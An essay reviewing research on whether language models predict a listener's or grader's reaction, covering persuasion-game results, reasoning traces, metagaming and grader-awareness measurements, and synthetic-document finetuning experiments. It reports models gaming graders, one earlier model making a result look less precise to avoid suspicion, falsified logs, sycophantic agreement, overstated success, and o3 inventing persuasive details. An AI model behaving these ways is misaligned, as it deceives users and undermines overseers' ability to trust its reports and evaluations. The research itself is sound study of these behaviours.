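People designed both PUMA and the re-ranking system to compare predicted reactions. An ordinary chat model has no separate step for this. It might make a similar comparison within its activations, but the success of the engineered systems is not evidence that it does. *ToMAP* (2025) describes a persuader with added modules for predicting counterarguments and the opponent's attitude. The paper's reason for adding them is that language models often have difficulty anticipating an opponent's beliefs.

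The gains from re-ranking are hard to interpret for the same reason. The 2.32-point gain for the Llama models shows that they weren't always choosing their most persuasive replies. They may have made no forecasts, or their forecasts may have been worse than the scoring model's. The smaller gains for commercial models don't show that those models forecast well, since their candidate replies may have been too similar for re-ranking to help much.

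A model can also learn to suit its readers without a planner. In *Mind2Dialogue*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated users with changing beliefs, goals and moods, and used an assistant that could see this hidden state to write the replies. They then trained ordinary models to imitate those replies from the visible conversation alone. On one test, the trained models followed users' preferences 27 to 41 percentage points more often. They may have learned to infer the hidden state, but they could also have learned to imitate the replies by directly associating what users say with how the informed assistant answered.

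Wei and colleagues ran a rare check on whether a model uses information about its reader without being told to. Before their main trial, they generated replies with and without the bodily signals, and with and without an instruction to use them. Judges saw signs of adaptation to the person's emotions in 99.6% of judgements when GPT-4 Turbo had both the signals and the instruction, 2.8% when it had only the signals, and 7.1% when it had neither. But variation in heart rate is an obscure cue, and a model that ignores it may still respond to a plainer one, such as "I wrote the poem".

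## Persuasion games that require finding out what the listener knows and wants

Jared Moore and his colleagues designed MindGames, the persuasion game with randomly varied listeners, so that all-purpose messages would rarely work. In one version, the persuader has to ask what the listener knows and values. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced the game and compared people with OpenAI's o1-preview and other models. In 2026, Moore and colleagues tested a later OpenAI model, o3, and added people as listeners.

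The game is meant to measure planning theory of mind, which means using a causal understanding of someone's beliefs and desires to plan how to change them. Most earlier tests only had models predict what a character in a story would do.

### Three proposals and four missing facts

The persuader and the listener, called the target, discuss three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of these things, and prefers the proposal whose effects have the highest total score by those preferences. Other versions of the game concern the Moon, ocean energy, schools and school lunches.

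The persuader sees all nine effects and has to get the target to choose one particular proposal, in eight messages of up to 300 characters. The target knows only five of the effects at the start. In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to find this out by asking.

The game below is invented, but its four missing facts are based on an example in the 2026 paper. The target likes safety, speed and trust equally. The persuader likes safety and speed but dislikes trust, so it wants A.

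| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Target's score at the start | After two chosen facts | After all four facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 (unknown to target) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | +1 (unknown to target) | +1 (unknown to target) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 (unknown to target) | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target initially prefers C. If the persuader discloses everything, the target switches to B, which the persuader doesn't want either. To win, the persuader has to disclose that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, and say nothing about B. If it discloses only the fact about A, then A and C tie, and the target keeps its initial preference for C.

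The target's values determine which facts help the persuader. If this target disliked fast development, the fact about A's speed would count against A, so a persuader who hasn't learned those values can't tell which facts to withhold.

### Playing against a rational bot

In Experiment 1 the target was a bot. GPT-4o classified each message by whether it disclosed facts or asked about the target's knowledge or values, and fixed rules determined the bot's reply. The bot answered questions truthfully, accepted every fact it received, gave no information unless asked, and was unaffected by rhetoric.

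Moore and colleagues ran about 200 games with o3 in each condition and compared them with 401 games that 124 people had played for the 2025 paper. When the target's knowledge and values were revealed, o3 succeeded in 65% of games and people in 22%. When they were hidden, o3 succeeded in 6% and people in 29%.

A persuader who discloses facts at random would also do badly. Of the nine facts, two are needed, two spoil the result and five make no difference. If the persuader makes n random disclosures, possibly with repeats, the chance of success is

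P = (7/9)ⁿ · [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance of disclosing both useful ones if the harmful ones are avoided. Their product peaks at 7.5% when n is 6. The researchers used a rounder 10% as their baseline, and o3's 6% wasn't significantly different from it.

In hidden games, people also asked more questions than o3 (an average of 6.1 versus 4.7) and disclosed fewer facts (2.5 versus 5.3). In revealed games, people asked about as many questions as o3 (3.4 versus 3.3) but still disclosed fewer facts (2.4 versus 4.0). In one hidden game, o3 disclosed four facts in its first message, praising its proposal for speed and public trust. It didn't ask about the target's values until its fourth message, and then learned that the target disliked both speed and public trust.

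The earlier model, o1-preview, had shown the same pattern. It succeeded in 78% of revealed games but didn't significantly beat the 10% baseline in hidden ones. In hidden games it disclosed about 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. People's success rate rose from 0% after one message to 20% after three and 29% after eight, while the models did about as well with one message as with eight.

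### Playing against people

Experiment 2 replaced the bot with people who were assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In Experiment 3, the targets used their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. Because these values weren't assigned, a persuader could also succeed by changing what the target cared about.

| Experiment and condition | Success, o3 | Success, people | Questions and facts per game, o3 | Questions and facts per game, people |
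|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, revealed | 66% | 35% | 2.2 and 3.7 | 1.4 and 1.7 |
| 2, hidden | 51% | 34% | 0.4 and 4.4 | 1.6 and 1.9 |
| 3, revealed | 94% | 54% | 1.1 and 4.9 | 1.3 and 1.8 |
| 3, hidden | 43% | 37% | 0.6 and 5.1 | 1.3 and 2.6 |

In both experiments, o3 did significantly better than people in the revealed condition but not in the hidden one. In Experiment 2, it asked more questions when it could already see the answers, the opposite of what a persuader looking for information would do.

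These figures come from few games. Of 413 games in Experiment 2, the researchers excluded 47 unfinished ones and 182 in which the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned values. That left 184, including 43 hidden games with o3. In Experiment 3, 146 of 422 games remained, and o3's 94% comes from only 18 of them. When the researchers included the mismatched games, o3 kept its advantage in the revealed condition in both experiments, but the difference between its revealed and hidden results in Experiment 3 was no longer significant.

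Moore and colleagues then worked out what the bot would have chosen given the facts disclosed in each conversation. In the hidden games of Experiment 2, it would have chosen the persuader's proposal 2% of the time, whether o3 or a person was persuading. The human targets' choices were almost never worse for them than the bot's would have been, so they weren't simply making mistakes. Some of the difference probably comes from ties, where the bot always kept its first preference but a person could help the persuader without being worse off.

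In Experiment 3, o3 also added details that weren't in the game. The materials gave only whether a proposal would raise, lower or not affect ocean energy, marine life and local income. o3 told one target about slow turbines with reef-like bases, a 2% royalty for coastal towns and a 12% rise in incomes within five years. She could easily have found these details persuasive regardless of what o3 had inferred about her.

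The researchers' analysis gives little support to their suggestion that o3 succeeded by flooding the conversation with information. The number of different game facts disclosed didn't predict success in either experiment, and in Experiment 2 longer messages were associated with less success after adjusting for other differences. The count doesn't include invented details, though, so it can't show whether those helped.

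### From losing the game to understanding by association

Moore and colleagues argue from these results that o3 understands minds by association, while people can also use a causal model. A causal model would let a persuader work out how changing one of the target's beliefs would change the target's choice. A persuader relying on association might know only that people who like something support proposals that increase it.

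In the hidden games, the bot's knowledge and values vary, and rhetoric doesn't work on it. The researchers therefore argue that a persuader can reliably beat chance only by finding out what the bot knows and values and planning around the answers. People beat chance, which the researchers take as evidence of planning theory of mind, but o3 didn't.

They then use the revealed games to narrow down the reason. o3 won most of those, so it could evidently follow the rules and pick useful facts. They argue that associations are enough in these games because the persuader only has to match facts to preferences it can see. They would expect the difference between conditions from a model that can use information about a mind but has no causal model for working out what information is missing.

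The researchers also use the counts of questions and facts as evidence. When the target's values were hidden, people asked almost twice as many questions and disclosed about as many facts as before. o3 asked somewhat more questions but also disclosed more facts, although it had less basis for choosing them. The researchers read this as a sign that o3 wasn't using a model of the target to guide what it disclosed. Because o3 persuaded people in Experiments 2 and 3 while asking very few questions, they conclude that persuasion doesn't require planning theory of mind.

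That last conclusion is well supported. The claim about association is weaker, because a player can lose a game that needs several abilities by lacking any one of them. The researchers write that the results don't identify a unique mechanism, and that limits in multi-step planning, working memory or keeping track of who knows what could also explain them. People succeeded in only 22% of revealed games, but that doesn't mean they can't predict the choice of someone whose preferences they can see. The 2025 paper suggests that many participants hadn't fully understood the instructions.

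*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether a model applies the same understanding of minds to different situations. GPT-4o predicted whether a character would open a nearby box or a distant basket, given which fruit he liked and what he believed each container held. The researchers then gave it a logically identical problem about seeing a film in 5 minutes or in 90. Its predictions for each problem resembled those of a model of human reasoning, but they correlated only moderately across the two (0.48), and its inferences about what the character wanted barely correlated (0.18). A single causal model should have given nearly the same answers to both. The study used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so its method is more relevant today than its result.

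### A shortcut through the game

Winning at MindGames doesn't strictly require a causal model either. The bot adds up the effects it knows about, so disclosing a fact that favours A or counts against B or C under the target's values helps the persuader, or has no effect if the target already knows it. A persuader can therefore win every game by asking what the target likes, disclosing every fact that favours A or counts against its rivals, and withholding the rest. A persuader could follow this rule out of habit, without working out what the target will end up believing.

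This weakens the human side of the contrast. The researchers acknowledge that their baseline covers only random disclosure and doesn't rule out simple rules of this kind. People's 29% is well above chance, but some of it may come from a familiar routine of asking what someone wants and then fitting the pitch to the answer.

It also bears on whether o3's success in revealed games shows that it chose its words by predicting their effects. There is a case that it did, though the revealed games can't distinguish prediction from the salesman's rule, which selects the same facts. The games were randomly generated, so a memorised pitch wouldn't have won 65% of them. Nor would a rule of giving the target what it prefers, because a target with all the facts prefers B. The simplest description of a persuader that discloses two facts and withholds two others is that it predicts how each would affect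 the target's choice.

A different kind of target could distinguish a persuader that follows the salesman's rule from one that predicts the reaction. Suppose the target becomes suspicious of anyone who mentions only the advantages of one proposal, and the persuader can see this. The salesman's rule would then fail, while a persuader that predicted the reaction would admit a drawback. In one revealed game that it lost to the bot, o3 mentioned a drawback of its proposal, a small rise in public trust. That might have earned it some credibility with a person, but it could only hurt its case with this bot.

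### Would o3 have won if it had asked first?

The 2025 paper has the best evidence that the models' difficulty was in asking. Moore and colleagues gave models four altered versions of the hidden game, with 20 games per version. Seeing one example of a perfectly played game raised o1-preview's success from about 20% to 60%. When the model had to choose from a fixed list of options for asking and disclosing, it succeeded 80% of the time, about as often as in revealed games. It could evidently use the target's answers once it had them. A hint that it might ask about preferences didn't have the same effect.

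By contrast, versions of Llama and GPT-4o without extended reasoning asked more questions in the altered games, and in some cases asked about everything the target knew and valued in every game. They still succeeded no more often, because their main difficulty was using the answers.

Moore and colleagues reply that asking the right questions is part of theory of mind, because it shows that the persuader has a model of what the other person might know or want. This is a reasonable definition of the ability they set out to measure. But a model can fail to seek information about a reader and still choose its words by predicting the reader's reaction when it already has that information. Chat users often provide it without being asked, as the poet does when she mentions her pride.

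Training can also teach a model to ask questions before it tries to persuade. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model during a conversation according to changes in a simulated listener's beliefs. The trained model learned to assess the listener before acting. Such a model might do much better in games where the listener's knowledge and wants are hidden, though it could have learned to do this as a routine.

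o3 may also have failed because of the bot's manner. People normally volunteer relevant information, and a model trained on human conversation may rely on that. Moore and colleagues accept that the bot may put such persuaders at a disadvantage. But the facts o3 disclosed to human targets would almost never have persuaded the bot, as they should have if those people had supplied the missing information and o3 had used it well. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, 2026) later introduced a more lifelike simulated target, which keeps an explicit record of its beliefs and updates them after each message. It scored 81 for human-likeness, against 80 for a human reference and 64 for ordinary language models playing the target. A hidden game with a target like this would show how much the bot's manner affects the results.

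Classifier errors are a smaller worry. In a check of 74 messages from the three experiments, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 disclosures and 3 of the 17 questions that a human rater found. When it missed a disclosure to the bot, the bot didn't learn the fact, which could help or hurt the persuader. GPT-4o also classified messages in the revealed games, where o3 did well, so it would have to make far more mistakes in the hidden games to explain o3's worse results there.

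### What later models can do

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and nobody seems to have published MindGames results for a newer model. Later models have done much better on related tasks, so o3's 6% is not a reliable upper limit for current language models.

The closest task is in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026), which tests 28 models, including some from the Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 series. The model plays on a team and reads a description of people entering and leaving a room while objects move between containers. One player will then have to name what is in a container. The model can ask someone, tell someone or pass, and it loses half a point by asking or telling. So it should tell a teammate something only if the teammate is wrong, and ask only if it has missed something.

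Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. Newer models matched people at judging what others knew, but they couldn't reliably tell when they were missing information themselves, which a persuader in a hidden game also has to notice. With reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect at both. The comparison with people is rough because only ten took part.

Ackerman also found some evidence that newer models keep track of beliefs. Adding irrelevant events to the story hardly affected models working without reasoning, but adding changes in what people believed made them less accurate. Ackerman acknowledges that models may still be matching patterns from their training text in some cases, such as when they lie to an opponent. Because the instructions list asking as one of three possible moves, the task resembles the menu version in which o1-preview already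 reached 80%. The results don't show that newer models would think of asking in an open conversation.

Newer models can also plan how to give someone a belief. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf et al., 2026), a model moves objects and sends characters in and out of rooms until each character believes what the instructions specify. For instance, it could make Olivia believe that a clock is still in the cupboard by sending her out before moving the clock. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the false-belief tasks, more than the human participants did. Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed between 34% and 48%, although they correctly answered 81–84% of the matching sets of questions about characters' beliefs.

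GPT-5's result makes it harder to argue that language models in general can't plan changes to other people's beliefs. But the model could see everything that happened and the characters always obeyed, so the task is closer to a revealed game than a hidden one. Every model's results also varied more than people's did across settings such as a hotel and a wedding. Slater and colleagues suggest that the models may rely more on associations with particular words, and don't rule out other shortcuts.

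*SNEAK* (2026) describes a test that scores messages on how useful they are and how much they give away. Models wrote useful messages but leaked much more than people did. Similarly, o3 had disclosed twice as many facts as people did in hidden games.

Some models also fail to exploit what they know about the other side. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery and warranty, and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. In some negotiations, one side received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The informed agents described those priorities accurately and early in their reasoning. But when only the seller had a list, the buyer got a better deal and the seller a worse one than when neither side had one. The seller tended to move towards what it thought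 the buyer wanted without getting enough in return. A preference-based rule would produce this behaviour. A seller that chose its offers by their predicted effect on its own outcome should have done at least as well with the list as without it.

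## Reasoning traces that predict a reader's or grader's verdict

As the car negotiation showed, what a model writes about another party doesn't reliably show how it uses that information. Still, a reasoning trace (a model's written chain of thought) can contain an explicit prediction of how someone will judge a particular reply. No probe has yet found such a prediction.

### A forecast in three parts

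A trace shows consultation most directly when it includes a possible action (the candidate y), the verdict the model expects for it (the prediction P(r | c, y)) and a choice made on that basis (the reply y*). Such a prediction is about a particular candidate, can differ between candidates and comes before the answer, so it meets three of the four conditions for a representation to count as evidence of consultation. The fourth condition is that changing the prediction changes the choice, and reading the trace can't establish that.

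Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reproduces short traces from early in the model's training. In one, the model had to define a group of website visits in an analytics tool. Nothing clearly indicated that anyone would grade the work, but the model considered whether the definition "matters for the grader". The definition could identify a goal by its name or its number, and the model expected that either would work. It then chose the name, calling it "more defensible/readable".

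All three parts are present, but the model expected the same verdict for both options, so the forecast didn't determine its choice. It chose based on readability, unless "defensible" meant defensible to the grader.

Another trace in the same card comes from a set of 780 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests, which Anthropic was screening for deliberate underperformance. In it, a version of Opus 4.8 without the usual safeguards against harmful requests faced two competing requirements. It favoured the one that was easier to check, reasoning that the grader would definitely mark a failure there as wrong but probably couldn't verify the other. A preference-based rule gives no reason to do this, since whoever set the task wanted both requirements met. A learned habit of meeting the checkable requirement first could still explain it.

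Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that an earlier version of the model found an answer it was not supposed to use, then made its result look less exact than it could have, reasoning that too much precision would seem implausible. Since this made the result less informative, the most natural explanation is that the model expected a checker to be suspicious. Anthropic saw such cover-ups only rarely, and not in the final version.

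### How often models reason about graders

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, counted reasoning about graders in two checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from o3's reinforcement learning. In 30–32% of transcripts from tests aimed at this behaviour, the checkpoints wrote that they were trying to satisfy a grader. In 39–42%, their final action was directed at the grader. GPT-5.4 mini assigned both labels, and it could label an action as grader-directed even when the trace mentioned no grader. By its labels, at least 7% of each checkpoint's transcripts contained a grader-directed action but no statement that the model was trying to satisfy a grader.

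These figures are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers chose tests likely to bring out such reasoning and neither checkpoint had received safety training. The researchers also describe the labelling as noisy and the transcripts they reproduce as cherry-picked.

The first figure also counts statements about graders that may not be predictions. In one published transcript, the user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model satisfied the grader instead of the user. It could have followed a rule to give the grader what it prefers, without comparing how the grader would react to each number. The share of traces that compare expected verdicts must therefore be lower than 30%, perhaps much lower.

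### How the reasoning grew during training

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) follows o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The paper uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, such as hidden tests or a monitor that the prompt doesn't mention. Metagaming became more common both in tests of misbehaviour and on hard engineering problems. The share of traces in which the model recognised that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in the tests of misbehaviour, but stayed at zero on the engineering problems.

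In a test that tempted the model to falsify a log of measurements, metagaming rose steadily while the traces stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

Another comparison varied which scores on a question-answering test would block the model's deployment. In one version, the prompt included a warning that scores above a threshold would block it, and in the other, that scores below the threshold would. The model mentioned being evaluated more often as training progressed only in the first version, where it had a reason to underperform. This suggests that the reasoning depends on the consequences of the score, though a warning against high scores may simply look more like a test.

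In a test where the model had to report its survey answers to a safety board, it considered more and more theories of what the environment rewarded, but its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated with no significant net change. If the model had been choosing those actions by predicting the verdict, we would expect the rate to shift as it considered more theories, unless the new theories implied the same actions as the old ones.

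Metagaming seems rare in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal OpenAI conversations with Codex, the company's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. They found these cases by flagging traces and then reading them, so they could have missed some.

The forum essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* objects to the concept of metagaming. It argues that any capable model will reason about where its prompt came from, and that the border of "the scenario" exists only in its writer's mind. A commenter writing as a co-author of the study accepts that the concept is loose. The rates of metagaming therefore depend partly on where a researcher draws that border, though this matters less for traces in which the model names a grader and lists what the grader will check.

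### Awareness of a grader that the trace leaves out

Anthropic also looked for reasoning about graders that doesn't appear in the trace. It sampled tens of thousands of episodes from Opus 4.8's reinforcement learning and took the activations at 50 random tokens in each. A system that translates activations into text wrote a short description of each activation, and a Claude-based classifier judged whether the description reflected reasoning about a grader or a scoring rubric. In about 5% of episodes, the classifier found such reasoning even though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

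A second classifier judged whether the model was trying to game the grader instead of doing the task as intended. It found this in 0.5% of all sampled episodes, including some whose prompts did mention grading. Anthropic doesn't trust the method to give precise rates. The classifiers may be wrong, and the 5% may be too low because fifty tokens are a small part of an episode. The figure is also an average over training and may not describe the released model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds that the evaluators come largely from the model's own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

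Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, also reports significant reasoning about being graded, which the model did not always verbalise. Awareness of graders increased during training, was lower in deployment settings, and varied between types of coding task. According to Digital Applied (2026), a secondary account of the card, hidden awareness appeared in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where the risk of gaming the grader was high.

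Anthropic also tested whether this awareness affects what the model does. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary of the Fable 5 results, steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is partial evidence for the fourth condition, because the representation apparently helped the model earn reward. However, steering can also make a model worse in general. When Anthropic suppressed related representations of evaluation in Opus 4.8, the quality of its output fell somewhat. A model could also represent the fact that someone will grade its work without forecasting the grade. If it had learned to take more care whenever its work is graded, removing that information would lower its reward without removing any forecast.

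Suspicion of this kind could also affect experiments on users. Anthropic reports that statements about being evaluated are significantly more common in the output of Claude Sonnet 5, one of the four models in the audience-removal test, than in that of earlier models. If the model suspects it is being tested, it may be writing for the evaluator in both conditions.

### Sentences that turn a model towards the user's answer

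No study of ordinary users has a count comparable to those for graders. The closest evidence concerns the point in a trace where a model gives in to the user. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026) tested four small reasoning models on school science questions that each model usually answered correctly when asked neutrally. In the test conversations, the user first talked about a worry or a personal experience, then asked the question and suggested a wrong answer.

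For each sentence in a trace, the researchers had the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. They then computed

importance = accuracy before the sentence − accuracy after it

and called a sentence a sycophantic anchor if its importance was at least 0.5. In 509 conversations with one of the models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they found 1,462 such sentences. Claude Opus 4.5 sorted these into six categories.

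| What the sentence does | Share of anchors |
|---|---|
| Gives plausible but wrong reasoning | 41.4% |
| Acknowledges the user's answer and aligns with it | 22.2% |
| Expresses confusion, then settles on the wrong answer | 17.8% |
| Misapplies a legitimate concept | 6.7% |
| Puts validating the user ahead of being correct | 6.1% |
| Admits that the answer fits badly but accepts it | 5.6% |

In one conversation, the user said that the 2011 tsunami had destroyed her grandmother's village in Japan. She then asked which geological events are most common along tectonic plate boundaries, and suggested tidal waves and sedimentation. The model at first leaned towards the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, but then wrote that, given what had happened to the village, it was leaning towards the user's answer. The log ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of her answer fell from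 5.4 to −2.4.

That sentence treats the family's loss as evidence about geology and doesn't predict that she would be hurt to hear she was wrong. The other published anchors are similar. In one, the user thought the answer was A and the model agrees "because that's instinctive", without predicting anything. The validation category comes closest to a prediction. Its examples concern keeping an encouraging tone and acknowledging a parent's frustration, which shows attention to the user's feelings, but they don't compare how the user would react to agreement and to correction.

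This evidence suggests that the models mostly accepted the claim or reasoned their way to agreeing with it, which fits the audience-removal result. But none of the six categories covers a predicted reaction. The classifier was also given each sentence alone, with a note that the sentence marked a point of agreement with the user, so it would have missed a prediction in the previous sentence. The models had at most eight billion parameters and chose between fixed answers, while the traces about graders mostly come from much larger models planning long tasks. This may explain some of the difference between the two sets of traces.

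"Anchor" also suggests a more lasting effect than the measurements support. The importances of a trace's sentences add up to the model's starting accuracy minus its final accuracy, which can't exceed 1. A trace can therefore contain more than two anchors only if accuracy recovers in between. The average was nearly three per conversation, which means many anchors must have marked temporary swings.

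The prompt had not settled the outcome either. Probes that separated anchors from other sentences with 73–78% accuracy were only 55–68% accurate at the end of the prompt, where guessing would give 50%. The models' tendency to agree with the user seems to build up as they write, which could be because they predict the user's reaction or because they reason badly.

Larger models can apparently describe what a user wants and still not act on it. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit", and gives the example of Claude Opus presenting its work as more successful than it is. The essay reports that Opus readily agrees that the user dislikes this, but almost never stops. A model that chose its words by predicting that user's approval should have stopped. This is one person's experience, but it fits a learned association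 better than a prediction of the user's reaction. The essay also says that models adapt to what they believe graders want, so the same model may rely on both learned associations and predictions.

### Written reasons and actual causes

Even when a model's reasoning explicitly predicts the reader's verdict, that prediction may not be why the model chose its words. Lanham and colleagues, cited by Duszenko and colleagues, found that models varied in how much their answers depended on their written reasoning. Anthropic considers Opus 4.8's reasoning a good reflection of what the model then does. But when Anthropic suppressed the model's awareness of being evaluated, the reasoning in the most affected scenarios often identified a problem that the final response ignored or left out.

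Long traces create a different problem, because they can contain a reason for almost anything. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes several nested levels of reasoning about what "they" would want the model to think "they" want, which permit nearly any interpretation. Højmark and colleagues had the same difficulty with o3. Its traces moved back and forth between theories of what the test was for, and the researchers could rarely attribute its actions to any one of them.

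A trace may also omit the decisive reason. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples late in o3's reinforcement learning to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had learned better reasons or had stopped writing down the old ones. In the question-answering test, however, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% over the same period. Training o3 to reason about rules against scheming also cut its covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI cautions in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* that greater awareness of being tested may have contributed.

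Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that, in some of the training of its recent models, graders could read the reasoning they were meant to ignore. Reinforcement learning could then favour traces that look good to a grader, and a model might leave out the forecasts that researchers hope to find. OpenAI presented evidence that the damage was limited, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

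Duszenko and colleagues' method suggests a better check than only reading the trace. A researcher could stop a trace just before the sentence that predicts a grader's verdict, insert the opposite prediction, and have the model finish the task many times. If the model's action changed to match the new prediction, the written prediction would be affecting the choice. This check would still miss any prediction the model doesn't write down, which is one reason Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about their graders instead of relying on traces.

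## Experiments that change what a model believes its grader rewards

If a model chooses its output by what it expects a grader to reward, changing that expectation should change the output, whether or not the model writes its reasons down. Researchers can change the expectation through synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat a claim as true, so that the model comes to believe it. The documents describe what the grader rewards, but nobody rewards the model for acting on them, just as the rats in the devaluation experiments learned about the pellets away from the lever. These experiments are the closest existing approach to a revaluation test.

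### Exploiting a bias without practice

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in preference models and to hide this, then had four teams investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure and repeat it on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained the model on documents about 52 biases that preference models supposedly have. According to the documents, for instance, recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, and health advice scores lower if it tells the user to see a doctor. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of these biases. They held back the other five and tried to remove every training example to which those five could apply.

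This reward training also made the model exploit the five held-back biases more often. Højmark and colleagues report that the models in the original experiment also came to act on the preferences described in their documents. The reward-trained model seems to have learned something general, such as doing whatever preference models rate highly. Learning only separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, would not have led it to exploit biases it had never practised.

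The result depended on training the model with direct preference optimisation, which used pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring replies. When Sheshadri and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on the high-scoring replies alone, it exploited the held-back biases less than it had after training on the documents. They suggest that their filter may have missed replies that could have exploited a held-back bias but didn't, so that fine-tuning taught the model not to exploit it.

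They also tested preferences that first appeared in a prompt. The model read several news articles, one of which revealed that a preference model, or another party such as an academic reviewer, liked a feature such as bullet points. It then answered a question about an unrelated article. Over the training of an earlier version based on Anthropic's Haiku, the difference between how much the model exploited the preferences of preference models and those of other parties grew by 11 percentage points. In Llama the increase was small and could have been due to chance. The Haiku result is useful because the comparison varies only who holds the preference.

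However, the researchers had given these models the disposition they were testing for. To produce the training replies for Llama, they told the model that its goal was to maximise the preference model's score and had it plan how to exploit the biases. The experiment shows that a language model can act on a description of what a scorer rewards, but not that ordinary training leads models to do so.

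### Why one belief is not enough

Højmark and colleagues wanted to measure this tendency in models that nobody had trained to have it. They used three style choices in Python code: building a list in one compact expression (a list comprehension) or with a loop, using single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program stop. None has a correct answer, so a model has little reason to change its style except to suit somebody's preference.

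For each preference, the team wrote a description of a world in which some party held it. A language model extracted facts from the description and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, including blog posts, internal memos and academic papers. The documents describe what the party rewards or prefers but never show an AI model complying, because a model trained on such examples could imitate them.

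In early experiments, each set of documents described only one party. When the team tried them on models trained to please a known party, behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. The models' reasoning showed that they were inferring one party's preferences from another's, which Højmark and colleagues call "belief transfer". For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents about an invented European Union regulation that favoured list comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must want its code to comply, and wrote list comprehensions.

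Because of belief transfer, instilling a single belief does not show why a model's behavior changes. If a model learns that graders reward list comprehensions and starts to write them, it may be trying to satisfy graders, or it may have inferred that users like list comprehensions too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions another possibility, that list comprehensions come to mind more easily after the model has read thousands of documents about them.

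The experiment gives the grader and users opposite preferences. One copy of the model reads documents in which the grader rewards list comprehensions and users prefer loops. Another copy reads documents with those preferences swapped. The team matched the number and length of the documents, and both sets cover the same parties and styles, so they differ only in who prefers what. If each copy writes in the style its grader rewards, familiarity with a style can't explain the difference. A tendency to follow users' preferences can't explain it either, as long as the model remembers what those preferences are.

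The method is called contrastive synthetic document finetuning. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law, which should matter little to a programmer.

### Why the belief stays out of the prompt

Stating the two preferences in the prompt would take much less work, but a capable model might recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues also expected that it might not believe the claims, which are false and often implausible.

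When the team told a model outright to please one party above all others, the prompt version correctly identified that party. In the same version, checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning leaned towards the grader, but the lean didn't consistently grow between an early checkpoint and a late one. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, favoured the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons when the conflict was stated in the user's message. After the team added a short label suggesting that the task concerned a "subtle bug", the model leaned away from the grader by 9 and 5 points.

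Højmark and colleagues conclude that the prompt version can detect an effort to satisfy graders but can't measure how strong it is. Their reasoning is somewhat circular, because it is partly that they expect such efforts to grow during reinforcement learning and so blame the method when it shows no growth. Five other tests with openly stated preferences didn't settle the matter. The early checkpoint scored higher on two, the late one scored higher on two, and they tied on the last. The reversal in GPT-5.5 is better evidence against the prompt version, because adding an irrelevant label shouldn't change the sign of a measure of whom a model tries to please.

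### The log-odds gap

Let R(G_f, D_¬f) be the rate at which a model shows feature f after reading that the grader G prefers f and the opposing party D prefers the alternative, ¬f. Let R(G_¬f, D_f) be the rate after reading the reverse. The gap is

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f)

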